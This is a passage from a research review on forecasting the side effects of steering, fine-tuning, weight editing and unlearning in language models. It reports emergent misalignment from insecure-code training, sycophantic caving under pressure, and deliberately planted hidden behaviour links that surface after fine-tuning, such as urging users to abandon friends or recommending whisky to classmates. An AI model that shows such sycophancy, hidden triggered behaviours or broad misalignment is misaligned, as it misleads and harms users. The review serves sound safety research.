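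Reasoning hardly drifted, with entanglement below 2% in every case. Social behaviour and moral or political judgement drifted most, by more than 10% in Llama and about 5% in the other two models. In the worst case, a social score fell by 76%. The social tests cover sycophancy, favouring particular brands, claiming human traits and trying to prolong the conversation.

Common sense about which behaviours belong together predicted side effects poorly. Removing refusals consistently made the models more sycophantic, but it severely worsened bias and moral judgement in Llama while barely affecting them in Qwen. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right.

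Two methods aimed at the same behaviour can also have different side effects. Siu and colleagues used two methods to reduce claims that Llama had no basis for. The first added the direction along which the example activations varied most, at every token. The second added the difference between two averages, only at tokens after the user's instruction. Both reduced unsupported claims, but the model contradicted the text it was given less often with the first method and more often with the second. The overlap between two behaviours therefore depends on which vector represents each behaviour and how a developer applies it.

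Siu and colleagues suggest that superposition may explain the entanglement, but they did not test this. They did show that entanglement depends on the steering settings. By default, they rejected any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Without that filter, entanglement often more than doubled when they steered refusal or hallucination.

### The sycophancy trade-off

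The best case that overlap predicts side effects comes from Ma and colleagues, who separated changing an answer under pressure from changing it in response to evidence. In their test, a model answers a question. If the answer is right, the user replies that a wrong answer seems better and asks whether the model is sure. If the answer is wrong, the model receives a reference note that supports the right one. The caving rate is the share of right answers the model abandons, and the updating rate is the share of wrong answers it corrects. A good model has a low caving rate and a high updating rate.

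Researchers trained four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to hold firm, using pairs of responses in which the preferred response kept the right answer. The largest trade-off came from Llama-3.1-8B on EX-FEVER, a set of true-or-false claims. Its caving rate fell by 32.9 percentage points, but its updating rate fell by 53.7 points when the evidence came as a neutral note and by 48.9 when the user presented it as their own claim. Across 16 combinations of model and dataset, training reduced caving in 12, and updating got worse in 9 of those 12. Some of these losses are tiny, such as Llama-3.1's 3-point loss on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, which amounts to about two questions. Training models both to hold firm and to update still left a trade-off in 7 of the 16 combinations.

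To look for an explanation inside the models, Ma and colleagues used attribution patching to rank neurons and attention heads by their contribution to each behaviour. On TruthfulQA, the two behaviours shared 32 to 45 of their top 50 neurons and 26 to 35 of their top 50 heads, depending on the model. Random lists of neurons would share almost none. The average cosine between the steering directions for caving and updating was also positive in all 16 combinations, ranging from 0.40 to 0.84.

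This explained a trade-off they had already seen and was not a forecast. But their tables make it possible to check whether more overlap went with a larger loss. The table below gives the share of the top 5,000 neurons common to both behaviours, the average cosine, and the changes after training against caving, with the evidence given as a neutral note.

| Model and dataset | Shared neurons | Cosine | Change in caving | Change in updating |
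|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, PopQA | 43% | 0.42 | −41.9 | +9.6 |
| Llama-3.1, TruthfulQA | 44% | 0.58 | −26.6 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1, AQuA | 66% | 0.61 | −25.9 | −18.3 |
| Llama-3.1, EX-FEVER | 71% | 0.58 | −32.9 | −53.7 |
| Gemma-3, PopQA | 47% | 0.40 | −41.6 | −3.4 |
| Gemma-3, TruthfulQA | 59% | 0.71 | −16.7 | −2.7 |
| Gemma-3, EX-FEVER | 78% | 0.55 | −5.3 | −5.2 |
| Gemma-3, AQuA | 80% | 0.68 | −4.2 | +1.9 |

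In Llama-3.1, the damage to updating corresponds closely to the amount of neuron sharing. The smaller Llama-3.2 shows the same pattern. Its updating improved by 5 to 7 points on the two datasets with the least sharing and fell by 18 to 19 points on the two with the most. Gemma is an exception. It shares more neurons than either Llama model on EX-FEVER and AQuA, yet its updating hardly declined. That may be partly because training hardly reduced its caving on those datasets, so there was little change that could affect updating. In the fourth model, Qwen3-8B, training did not reduce caving on any dataset, so there is no trade-off to compare.

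The cosine was a worse predictor than the neuron count. In Llama-3.1 it was 0.58 on both TruthfulQA and EX-FEVER, but updating rose by 0.1 points on TruthfulQA and fell by 53.7 points on EX-FEVER.

Both measures of overlap may also be too high for reasons unrelated to sycophancy. The attribution scores measure each neuron's effect on the margin between the right answer and a wrong one. In EX-FEVER the answer is always true or false, so neurons that promote those two words could rank highly for both behaviours, whatever makes the model change its answer. Each steering direction is the average activation with a follow-up message minus the average without one, so both directions include the effect of receiving any follow-up. If that effect supplied half of each vector's squared length, the cosine would be 0.5 even if the vectors had nothing else in common. A neutral second message would be a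 fairer baseline than random neurons, just as randomly placed lesions are a fairer baseline for a brain map than zero.

If the overlap causes the trade-off, removing it should help. Ma and colleagues therefore subtracted from each steering vector the part that lay along the other:

v₁′ = v₁ − [(v₁ · v₂) / ‖v₂‖²] v₂

At a cosine of 0.6, this leaves 80% of the vector's length. They counted a steering setting as selective if it improved updating with both kinds of evidence without increasing caving. On TruthfulQA, the number of selective settings rose from 5 to 10 out of 36. This is weak support, because the test set has only 120 questions and several of the successes depend on one extra correct answer under each kind of evidence. In Llama-3.1, the number fell from 2 to 1.

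Making vectors perpendicular can also weaken them. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that vectors for five personality traits had cosines as high as 0.68 (between extraversion and openness). Removing all the overlap made steering substantially less effective. Some of the overlap may come from the example texts used to compute the vectors. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) plotted examples written to show either warmth or sycophancy, and found almost none that were warm without being sycophantic. Making the two vectors perpendicular didn't change that.

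### Cosine tested on 67 behaviours

To test how well overlap forecasts side effects in general, rather than in one trade-off, Ong and colleagues steered three models towards about 50 behaviours, one at a time, and scored every answer on all 67 behaviours in their list. Between 33 and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale. Steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007.

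On behaviours held out from the fit, the cosine between two steering vectors accounted for 6% of the variation in these effects in Gemma-3-4B, 1% in Gemma-3-12B and 19% in Qwen2.5-7B. The best of several corrected versions reached 23%, but the best version differed between models, so a developer would not know in advance which to use.

Part of the problem is that a cosine is symmetric, while side effects can depend on which behaviour is steered. Among pairs of behaviours where steering each one significantly changed the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26% of cases. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. No symmetric measure can forecast both effects, so a matrix of cosines has the same limitation here as a functional connectivity matrix.

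The forecast that Ong and colleagues propose is asymmetric. They estimate the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j as

M̂ᵢⱼ = (Wvᵢ) · rⱼ

Here vᵢ is the steering vector, W is a matrix that predicts the activations a few layers later, and rⱼ is a probe, a direction used to detect behaviour j in those later activations. They fitted W and the probes to ordinary text, without steering. For behaviours they had not used to choose the method's settings, the forecast ranked the side effects of steering with an average correlation of 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the plain cosine. When they ran the steering and applied the probes to the real activations instead of the predicted ones, the correlation was still only 0.33 to 0.45, so most of the remaining error seems to come from the probes rather than W.

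The forecast was better at predicting whether a behaviour would increase or decrease than how much it would change. The size of the change depends mainly on the affected behaviour, since some behaviours change whichever behaviour is steered. A single pattern, running from terse to elaborate answers, accounted for about 64% of the variation in the whole matrix. This pattern makes many pairs of behaviours look linked when each is just sensitive to steering, much as one dominant pattern in the connectome shapes many brain maps.

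Results for individual traits are mixed. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering a model to be more nervous also made it more careless, as expected from the positive correlation between the two vectors, but carelessness rose only 18% as much as nervousness. But *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) found that steering each of several traits, such as autonomy and persistence, shifted the same general tendency to act independently, although no two of the vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.086.

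*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports a vector that worked on a second benchmark even though it aligned with none of the other vectors. This is a weaker counterexample, because the vector came from layer 3 and the paper compared each vector at its own layer. Vectors from different layers can have a low cosine because the model represents the same thing differently at each depth.

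### A link that the directions do not show

In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately linked behaviours, so they knew where each link came from. They wrote 1,000 documents about each of three fictional characters, in formats such as encyclopedia entries and news articles, and mixed them with an equal amount of ordinary web text. One character loves owls and acacia trees. Another studies quantum computing to conquer humanity. The third, Ducky, explains science in the voice of a rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends.

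They trained Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B on these documents as plain text. Afterwards, both models showed the behaviours rarely or never, so an ordinary test would have found nothing wrong. The team then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of a character's two behaviours, such as the rubber-duck voice. The other behaviour appeared in 23 to 93% of responses, depending on the model and character. The same fine-tuning never produced the other behaviour in models that had not been trained on the documents.

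The link was fairly specific. When the team instead trained Qwen to prefer cats or eagles, or to explain science like a schoolteacher or Mickey Mouse, the hidden behaviour appeared in at most 10% of responses, compared with 49 to 93% after training on the character's own behaviour. The link did not always work in reverse. Training on the acacia preference brought out the owl preference in every response, but training Qwen to discourage friendships never brought out the duck voice. Hahm and colleagues suggest that the friendship answers, which were written in an ordinary style, may have taught the model not to sound like a duck.

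These documents presented two traits as belonging together, for instance by treating a love of owls as typical of the character who also loves acacias. Traits that merely appear on the same web pages might form weaker links.

Steering produced the hidden behaviour too. Hahm and colleagues computed a vector for the target behaviour and added it at each of Qwen's 32 layers in turn, at several strengths. At the best setting, the hidden behaviour appeared in 60% of responses for the owl character, 90% for the quantum character and 70% for Ducky. It did not appear at any setting in a model that had not been given the documents.

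They then removed the overlap, using the same subtraction as Ma and colleagues, so that the vector was perpendicular to the one for the untargeted behaviour at the layer where they added it. The targeted behaviour still reached 100%. The untargeted behaviour still appeared in up to 70%, 80% and 60% of responses for the three characters, although the most effective layers and strengths shifted. Each figure is the highest from a large sweep with only ten responses per setting, so a single response changes it by ten percentage points. Removing the overlap clearly did not eliminate the link between the behaviours, though it could have weakened the link somewhat without this test detecting the change.

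Like the first-order forecast, overlap captures only the direct route. Training on the documents changed the weights, so the two behaviours may be linked through how later layers process the targeted behaviour. Comparing directions at one layer cannot show such a link.

The two behaviours could still share a direction that the subtraction only partly removed. Suppose each vector has one part specific to its behaviour and one part that stands for the character:

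v₁ = a + p and v₂ = b + p

If a, b and p have length 1 and are at right angles, the cosine between the vectors is 0.5. Subtracting the projection leaves

v₁′ = a + ½p − ½b

This vector is perpendicular to v₂, but it still contains half of the push towards the character. If later layers respond strongly to p, the second behaviour can appear anyway. Testing this would require finding p and removing it.

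Links can also form chains. In another experiment, the team added 1,000 documents pairing each character's hidden behaviour with a third one. For Ducky, these documents linked discouraging friendships to recommending whisky as a birthday present for classmates. After fine-tuning on the duck voice alone, the model recommended whisky in 64% of responses. The third behaviour appeared in 71% of responses for the quantum character and 100% for the owl character. A check of the collection found no document that described the first and third behaviours together, so a developer who searched it for text linking rubber ducks to whisky would find nothing. In a matrix of links between behaviours, such a connection appears only in the square of the matrix, which counts two-step paths.

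### When the shared direction is the link

Emergent misalignment is the best-known case in which training one behaviour changes others. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Other teams have since produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports.

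*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes one explanation, which is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and later training selects a helpful assistant from among them. Insecure code fits a malicious or sarcastic character better than a competent assistant, so training on it shifts the model towards that sort of character and its other habits.

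Several results support using overlap to predict side effects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared models fine-tuned on different kinds of harmful data and found that three of the five highest-ranked attention heads were the same in all of them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions associated with the misaligned character and removed them from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning. Broad misalignment did not develop. When the same number of random directions were removed instead, the model gave misaligned answers 27.5% of the time. Adding the identified directions to an unmodified model produced misalignment, and adding them more strongly produced more.

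The misalignment rate was still 0% when the team made the directions perpendicular to the one for the model's normal assistant character before removing them. This check mattered because the original directions overlapped considerably with the assistant direction (a cosine of 0.565), so removing them might only have disrupted the assistant. The team found the shared direction, removed it and saw the side effect disappear, which is the test that was missing for Ducky.

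*Where is the Mind?* (2026) suggests why fine-tuning a model to write insecure code would also make it produce other malicious output. Fine-tuning can have roughly the same effect as adding a constant vector to the residual stream. If the model already has a direction that makes later layers produce both insecure code and other malicious output, moving along it is easier than learning to write insecure code separately. The side effect would then result from connections that existed before fine-tuning.

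### Forecasting trait shifts from training data

If fine-tuning moves a model along directions that already exist, a developer might be able to forecast the shift by measuring those directions first. Persona vectors, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, can be used this way. A persona vector is a steering vector for a trait, computed by prompting the model to show the trait and then to suppress it. *Where is the Mind?* reports that these vectors predict and control the personality shifts that narrow fine-tuning produces. To screen a dataset, a developer can run its examples through the model before training and measure how far they lie along the vector for a trait such as dishonesty.

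Such a forecast requires the direction to stay the same during training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers some reassurance, because vectors extracted early in OLMo-3-7B's pretraining still steered the finished model.

A developer has to compute a separate persona vector for every trait worth checking, and one who trained a model to like owls is unlikely to think of checking its opinion of acacia trees. The method works best when the training examples lie along the side effect's vector. Hahm and colleagues' steering results suggest that a link can persist without that overlap, although they did not test persona vectors for screening data.

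Any such screen should also be compared with reading the data. Anthropic found that a dataset of business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, although nothing about the data looked risky. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built 6,575 small datasets that look like ordinary training data but cause one of eight unwanted behaviours. They tested predictions on 64 datasets that ranged from obvious to surprising. In 63% of trials, machine learning researchers picked a behaviour that the data would cause, compared with 50% by chance. A leading language model scored 86%. A persona vector should have to beat that baseline, which requires no access to the activations of the model being trained.

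A different kind of forecast uses earlier training runs. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe advice on one topic, such as medicine, and measured how often they gave unsafe advice on others, such as home repairs. They also trained the models to be sycophantic. For each pair of topics, the two rates followed a line:

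Φ⁻¹(rate on new topic) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(rate on trained topic)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into the matching point on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The slope β measures how readily the behaviour spreads. A line fitted to four models predicted the fifth with a median R² of 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. This method forecasts how one trait spreads across topics, but not which other traits will appear. It also needs the rate on the trained topic, so it can only be used after training.

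Changing the learning rate or training length mostly moved a model along the same line, so it reduced the spread of unsafe advice mainly by teaching the model less unsafe advice to begin with. Changing only the last three layers lowered the line's slope. For advice on home repairs after medical training, β was 0.37 when only the last three layers were changed and 0.63 when only the first three were. If α were −1 in both cases, a model that gave unsafe medical advice 84% of the time would give unsafe repair advice 26% of the time with the last layers changed and 36% with the first.

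One possible reason is that a change to the last layers has fewer later components to spread through. But sycophancy spread equally well from early and late layers, and steering did not show the same steady decline with depth, so distance from the output isn't the whole explanation.

### What a cosine is good for

A high cosine between the vectors for two behaviours is a good reason to look for a side effect, especially if both vectors come from the same layer and from examples that differ only in the behaviour of interest. The evidence for a link becomes strong if removing the shared direction also removes the side effect, as it did with emergent misalignment.

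A low cosine is much less informative, because later layers can connect two directions that do not overlap. Developers often check whether a steering vector is safe by measuring its cosine with the direction for refusing harmful requests. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between that cosine and the measured effect on refusal, so a vector that passes the check may still weaken refusals.

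Prompting a model can reveal links between behaviours that aren't visible in their directions. Hahm and colleagues wrote system prompts telling the trained Qwen to show only the targeted behaviour, for example by being a cheerful rubber duck. With no further training, the hidden behaviour appeared in 56% of responses for the owl character, 47% for the quantum character and 45% for Ducky, and never in a model that hadn't read the documents. Before fine-tuning, a developer could likewise prompt for the intended behaviour and check the answers for as many other behaviours as possible. The developer may then be able to remove any link this reveals. When Hahm and colleagues trained the model to stop producing the hidden behaviour before fine-tuning it on the targeted one, the hidden behaviour never appeared afterwards.

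## Can the side effects of editing a model's weights be forecast?

Unlike steering, a change to a model's weights affects how the model processes every later text, including texts the developer never thought to test. Each new edit also starts from weights that earlier edits have altered, so a forecast that was right for the first edit may be wrong by the hundredth.

Most research on this problem studies facts rather than linked behaviours, because it is easier to say which answers should change and which should not. A developer may edit one fact, fine-tune a model on many new ones, or try to remove a whole subject (unlearning). Researchers call the consequences for other knowledge ripple effects. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) found that even the best editing method of the time severely affected 16.51% of unrelated facts, as measured inside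 the model.

### How one edit reaches other facts

The standard editing methods, ROME and its successor MEMIT, treat part of an MLP as a lookup table. At the last token of a subject's name, the first half of the MLP produces a vector k, the key. A matrix W then turns the key into a value, v = Wk, which carries what the model knows about the subject. To edit a fact, ROME first finds a value v* that would produce the new answer. It then changes W so that the subject's key retrieves v*, while disturbing the other stored values as little as possible overall:

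W′ = W + δ(C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ / (kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ)

Here kₑ is the key of the edited subject, δ = v* − Wkₑ is the change in its value, and C is the sum of kkᵀ over the stored keys. Multiplying W′ by the key kⱼ of some other fact shows what happens to that fact:

Δvⱼ = pδ, where p = kₑᵀC⁻¹kⱼ / kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ

The edit moves every other value in the same direction as the edited one, but only by a fraction p of the distance, where p measures how much the two keys overlap. The edit therefore acts like steering whose strength depends on the input, with strength 1 for the edited subject and p for any other input. The C⁻¹ term gives less weight to directions that many keys share, much as a specificity test gives less weight to hubs in a brain map.

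Suppose C is the identity matrix and each value has two entries, the support for French and for Russian as a person's native language. The model stores (0, 3) for both the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky. A developer changes Mayakovsky's value to (3, 0), so δ is (3, −3). Mayakovsky's key is (1, 0), and the effect on Bukovsky depends on Bukovsky's own key.

| Bukovsky's key | Overlap p | New value (French, Russian) | Answer |
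|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 3) | Russian |
| (0.4, 0.92) | 0.4 | (1.2, 1.8) | Russian |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (1.8, 1.2) | French |

At an overlap of 0.4, the model still answers correctly about Bukovsky, but the right answer's lead shrinks from 3 to 0.6. Suppose the developer then makes the same edit to a third person, whose key also overlaps Bukovsky's by 0.4 but does not overlap Mayakovsky's. Bukovsky's value becomes (2.4, 0.6) and the answer becomes wrong, although neither edit alone would have changed it.

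The formula also predicts that an edit to one fact about a subject will carry over in full, at the edited layer, to the subject's other facts. A token's key depends only on that token and the ones before it, so "Mayakovsky" has the same key in "Mayakovsky spoke" and "Mayakovsky was born in". The overlap is therefore exactly 1, and only later layers can keep an edit to one fact from changing the other.

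### Overlap between keys

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived the fraction p and measured it for every pair of 128 facts in 11 models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B. Most overlaps were close to zero, and larger models had less overlap, but a few pairs overlapped almost completely. In the first layer of GPT-J, p was 1.00 for Mayakovsky and Bukovsky, and for "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1".

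Spelling may explain such pairs better than Hu and colleagues' view that they are closely related knowledge. Both surnames end in "-ovsky" and both systems' names end in ".1", and a first-layer key at the last token depends mostly on that token. If spelling is the explanation, comparing the last few characters would give the same forecast. Hu and colleagues did not report such a baseline, or test whether p predicts which facts an edited model gets wrong, so their result explains side effects but does not yet forecast them.

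They also conclude that interference grows in proportion to the number of edits, but this does not follow from the overlaps they found, which average zero. If edits were unrelated, their effects would partly cancel, and 100 edits would do about 10 times the damage of one. In practice, edits seem to cancel less than this. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026) found that successive edits to models of images and text increasingly changed the same small set of weights, mostly in the same direction. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) describes drift in unrelated behaviour as MEMIT edits accumulate.

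*EngramEdit* (2026) provides better evidence that overlap matters. The method edits a memory in which short sequences of tokens have their own stored vectors, so facts overlap only if they use the same entry. After 5,000 edits, 433 facts shared an updated entry with another fact, and 48 of the 49 failed edits were among them. The failure rate was 11% with sharing and 0.02% without. A developer could in principle check for shared entries before editing, but 89% of the flagged edits would be false alarms. The check would also only help predict whether edits interfere with one another, because damage to facts outside the edited set was similar with and without sharing.

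Another test is to remove the overlap and see whether the damage stops. AlphaEdit restricts each edit to directions that the keys of protected facts do not use, which makes p zero for those facts. *SUIT* (2025) reports that models kept 100% of the answers in one preservation test after AlphaEdit edits and 7% after MEMIT edits. But MEMIT's edits may have gone wrong for some reason other than overlap, since MEMIT also scored only 13% when questions used another name for the edited subject. Even with AlphaEdit, accuracy on other facts about the edited subject was only 60%, which fits the forecast that those facts share a key.

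Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, varied the overlap in fine-tuning. They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not. Its accuracy on other known facts fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak, but held steady when they left out the unknown facts. They then taught models facts about invented entities. When the entities had realistic names, such as the city "Bergadena", forgetting grew sharply with the number of facts. When the names were random codes, the models forgot almost nothing, even with a million new facts, so the quantity of new information alone cannot be the cause. But a simple measure of text similarity would give the same forecast, because "Bergadena" looks more like the name of a real city than a random code does.

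Key overlap may also miss important side effects that arise through attention. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) argues that ROME and MEMIT work by hijacking attention rather than by changing what the model has stored, and notes that earlier work linked the same excess attention to damage elsewhere. The formula for p is exact for the output of the edited matrix but leaves out attention in later layers.

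### Similarity between gradients

Fine-tuning usually changes many matrices at once, and gradients can take account of all of them. Let gₓ and g_y be the gradients of the loss on facts x and y with respect to the weights. One small training step on x, with learning rate η, changes the loss on y by about

ΔL_y ≈ −η gₓ · g_y

Learning x also improves y if their gradients point in similar directions, and harms y if they point in opposite directions. *Confess What You Know* (2026) explains that gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, reverses the learning step, so it most harms facts with gradients similar to x's. Comparing gradients in this way is the first-order forecast used for steering, applied to weights instead of activations.

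In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) edited facts in GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B with ROME and MEMIT, then asked questions whose answers should change as a result. If an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio Syrian, for example, the model should infer that he speaks Arabic. To predict whether the model would answer such a question correctly, they took the gradients of the probabilities of the edited fact's answer and the related question's answer, and computed the cosine between them. The cosine correlated with success on these questions at up to 0.85.

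The 0.85 correlation is weaker evidence than it appears. The points form two clusters, which Qin and colleagues attribute to successful and failed edits, and two clusters can produce a high correlation even if the cosine predicts little within each. They didn't test the measure on held-out cases or compare it with a text baseline. More importantly, the 0.85 applies to changes the developer wants. They found no significant correlation for answers that should have stayed the same. Qin and colleagues take this as confirmation that the measure is specific to ripple effects, but forecasting harm requires a measure that works on those answers.

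Gradients did help explain one kind of error. After the edit, the models often answered "Syria" even when asked what language DiCaprio speaks. For that question, the gradient for "Syria" was much closer to the edited fact's gradient than the gradient for "Arabic" was.

### Which examples will a model forget?

In *What Will My Model Forget?*, Jin and Ren (2024) tested whether such side effects can be forecast. They corrected one wrong answer at a time in BART0 and FLAN-T5, models with 0.4 to 3 billion parameters, and checked which of 3,600 earlier examples the model then got wrong. Each correction typically caused errors on 1 to 10% of them, often for no obvious reason. For example, correcting a question about public relations made FLAN-T5 misjudge whether two questions about losing weight were duplicates. The correction had lowered the logits for "not" and "duplicates", which did not matter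 for the public relations question. But about a tenth of that change carried over to the weight-loss example, enough to change the answer because the model had only narrowly favored the correct one.

They compared three forecasts on corrections held out from training. The first used only how often earlier corrections had made the model forget an example. The second used the overlap between the final-layer activations of the corrected example and the one that might be forgotten. The third used a similarity measure learned from past forgetting. The table gives the F1 score for each forecast.

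| Model and weights changed | Past frequency | Activation overlap | Learned similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART0, output layer only | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| BART0, all weights | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| FLAN-T5 (780M), output layer only | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| FLAN-T5 (780M), all weights | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.52 |

Activation overlap works when only the output layer changes, because the first-order formula then depends only on that overlap. When all the weights change, it does worse than a baseline based solely on how fragile each example is. Learned similarity beat that baseline in every comparison, though by little in FLAN-T5. Its lead in BART0 was also small on types of task absent from its training (0.50 against 0.46), and its score fell to 0.35 without the frequency information.

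In a follow-up with larger models, *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, Jin and Ren (2024) fine-tuned on whole tasks and measured the damage to as many as 140,000 documents from the original training data. In OLMo-1B, the correlation between the damage to a document and its similarity to the task was below 0.1, whether they compared words, text embeddings or gradients. This is consistent with the results of Kaplan and colleagues, who tested specific facts that closely resembled the new ones. Most web documents have little to do with any given task, and the damage to them depends largely on how easily the model forgets them in general.

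A pattern with one number per task and one per document accounted for more than half of the variation in forgetting in the OLMo models. Jin and Ren therefore forecast forgetting the way a shop predicts a customer's tastes from other customers' ratings. They measured the damage to 30 documents after the model learned a new task, then predicted the damage to the rest using results from earlier tasks. For OLMo-7B-Instruct, this gave an F1 of 0.58 on familiar kinds of task, compared with 0.56 for adding a task effect to an example effect, 0.55 for learned text similarity and 0.06 for guessing. On unfamiliar kinds of task, it did no better than adding the two effects. Simple patterns also explained less of the variation in newer models. Three patterns accounted for over 88% of it in Pythia and about 65% in OLMo2.

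Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, suggest why gradients forecast side effects poorly even though they describe small changes well. They tracked each fact's margin, the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the most likely wrong one, in models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A first-order model predicted how small weight changes would affect the margins, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998. Yet five forecasts of forgetting based on that model failed on new data. In Qwen3-0.6B, forgetting a single fact required a weight change about 18 times larger than any they had used to validate the first-order model.

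Su and Zhang then tried the more modest task of setting an upper limit on the probability that a training run makes the model forget a given fact. The limit covers only facts whose margin is large compared with R, which measures how much training alters the fact's sensitivity to weight changes. It held in all 112 conditions they tested, whereas a version that ignored R failed in 14. They noticed this pattern partway through, but two preregistered studies with 43 conditions then supported it. The method needs one complete run of the same training first, so it can forecast the effect of reordering the same data but not the effect of new data.

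### Damage from unlearning

Unlearning tends to damage knowledge close to its target. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods that aim to remove knowledge useful for biological weapons from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its 352,961 questions covered Wikipedia topics at increasing distances from the target, measured by dissimilarity between text embeddings. Accuracy fell most near the target and, for nearly every method, recovered further away.

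The shape of this curve depended far more on the method than on the model. It was nearly the same across four base models for one method and across two for another. A curve from one model can therefore serve as a rough forecast for another, just as a normative connectome is used in place of a patient's own. But the curve gives only an average for each distance, so it can't predict which nearby topics the edit will harm.

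*PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) forecasts how much unlearning will damage a model's performance on particular sets of text. The researchers made 100 sets of 50 Wikipedia passages and trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to forget each set separately. When they used gradient ascent on Llama, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose 5.2-fold on the target passages, 3.8-fold on other passages about the same subject, and 2.4-fold on passages about unrelated subjects. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 percentage points respectively.

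The forecast used 80 features of the target text and the text at risk, such as length and the distance between average embeddings. It used no information about the model's weights or activations. The table gives R² for a subject held out from training, and each range spans the results from three kinds of regression.

| Unlearning method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.57 to 0.71 | 0.26 to 0.75 |
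| NPO | 0.54 to 0.58 | 0.39 to 0.69 |
| UNDIAL | 0.61 to 0.87 | 0.86 to 0.89 |

These scores are high for a forecast that ignores the network, and any measure of connectivity should have to beat them. Su and colleagues did not make that comparison. The forecast's exact accuracy is also uncertain, because they report a rank correlation for UNDIAL in Llama of at least 0.86 in one place and 0.59 in another, apparently for the same test. Some of the accuracy may again come from identifying fragile texts, since the features describe the text at risk as well as its relation to the target.

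Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, used a kind of network to measure how entangled each fact is with the rest of a model's knowledge. Before unlearning, models recalled the more entangled facts more often (r = 0.39 to 0.51), and afterwards the relationship reversed. The paper uses this to predict which of the targeted facts will leak out despite unlearning, but it doesn't predict what else the model will lose.

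### Forecasting compared with trying the edit

A developer can copy a model, edit the copy, test it and delete it. A forecast is useful only if it takes less work than that or helps the developer decide what to test.

Forecasting with key overlap takes far less compute than testing the edited model. Once a developer has stored the keys of 10,000 facts, forecasting one edit's effect on all of them takes 10,000 dot products, while testing takes 10,000 runs of the edited model. Gradient similarity usually takes more compute than testing, because it needs a forward and a backward pass for each fact, whereas testing needs only forward passes. Storing the gradients for reuse is hardly practical, as a full gradient for a 7-billion-parameter model fills about 14 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. The probability limit takes even more compute. Going by Su and Zhang's description, the measurements for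 a 40-step run take about 1,600 training steps.

Learned forecasts take little compute to use, but setting them up takes much more. The text-based forecast for unlearning needed 90 unlearning runs for each combination of model and method, so it is useful only when there are many more than 90 candidates to screen. Jin and Ren's matrix method needs at least the first tenth of the new training run before it can forecast the rest.

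Forecasts have so far been most useful for preventing damage during training. When Jin and Ren corrected a series of errors in BART0, the model lost 9.3% of its accuracy on earlier examples. Mixing random earlier examples into the training cut the loss to 5.8%, and choosing the most often forgotten ones cut it to 4.6%. Choosing the examples most at risk, as forecast from learned similarity, cut it to 1.6%, close to the 0.9% they achieved by replaying the examples the model had actually forgotten.

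## Where does the comparison between brains and transformers mislead?

Some differences between brains and transformers make side effects easier to forecast in transformers, while others make them harder.

### Is a complete wiring diagram enough?

Developers know every weight in a transformer, which gives them a clear advantage over neurologists, who use average maps in which each point covers many thousands of neurons. It is less clear how much a better map would help neurologists. Biologists can test this in animals with small brains, whose wiring they have mapped down to single synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal to each other.

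The nematode worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, 188 of them in the head. Randi, Sharma and colleagues bred worms whose neurons respond to light, stimulated the head neurons one at a time and recorded the activity of the others (*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, 2023). Across 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. The second neuron reliably responded to the first in 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%.

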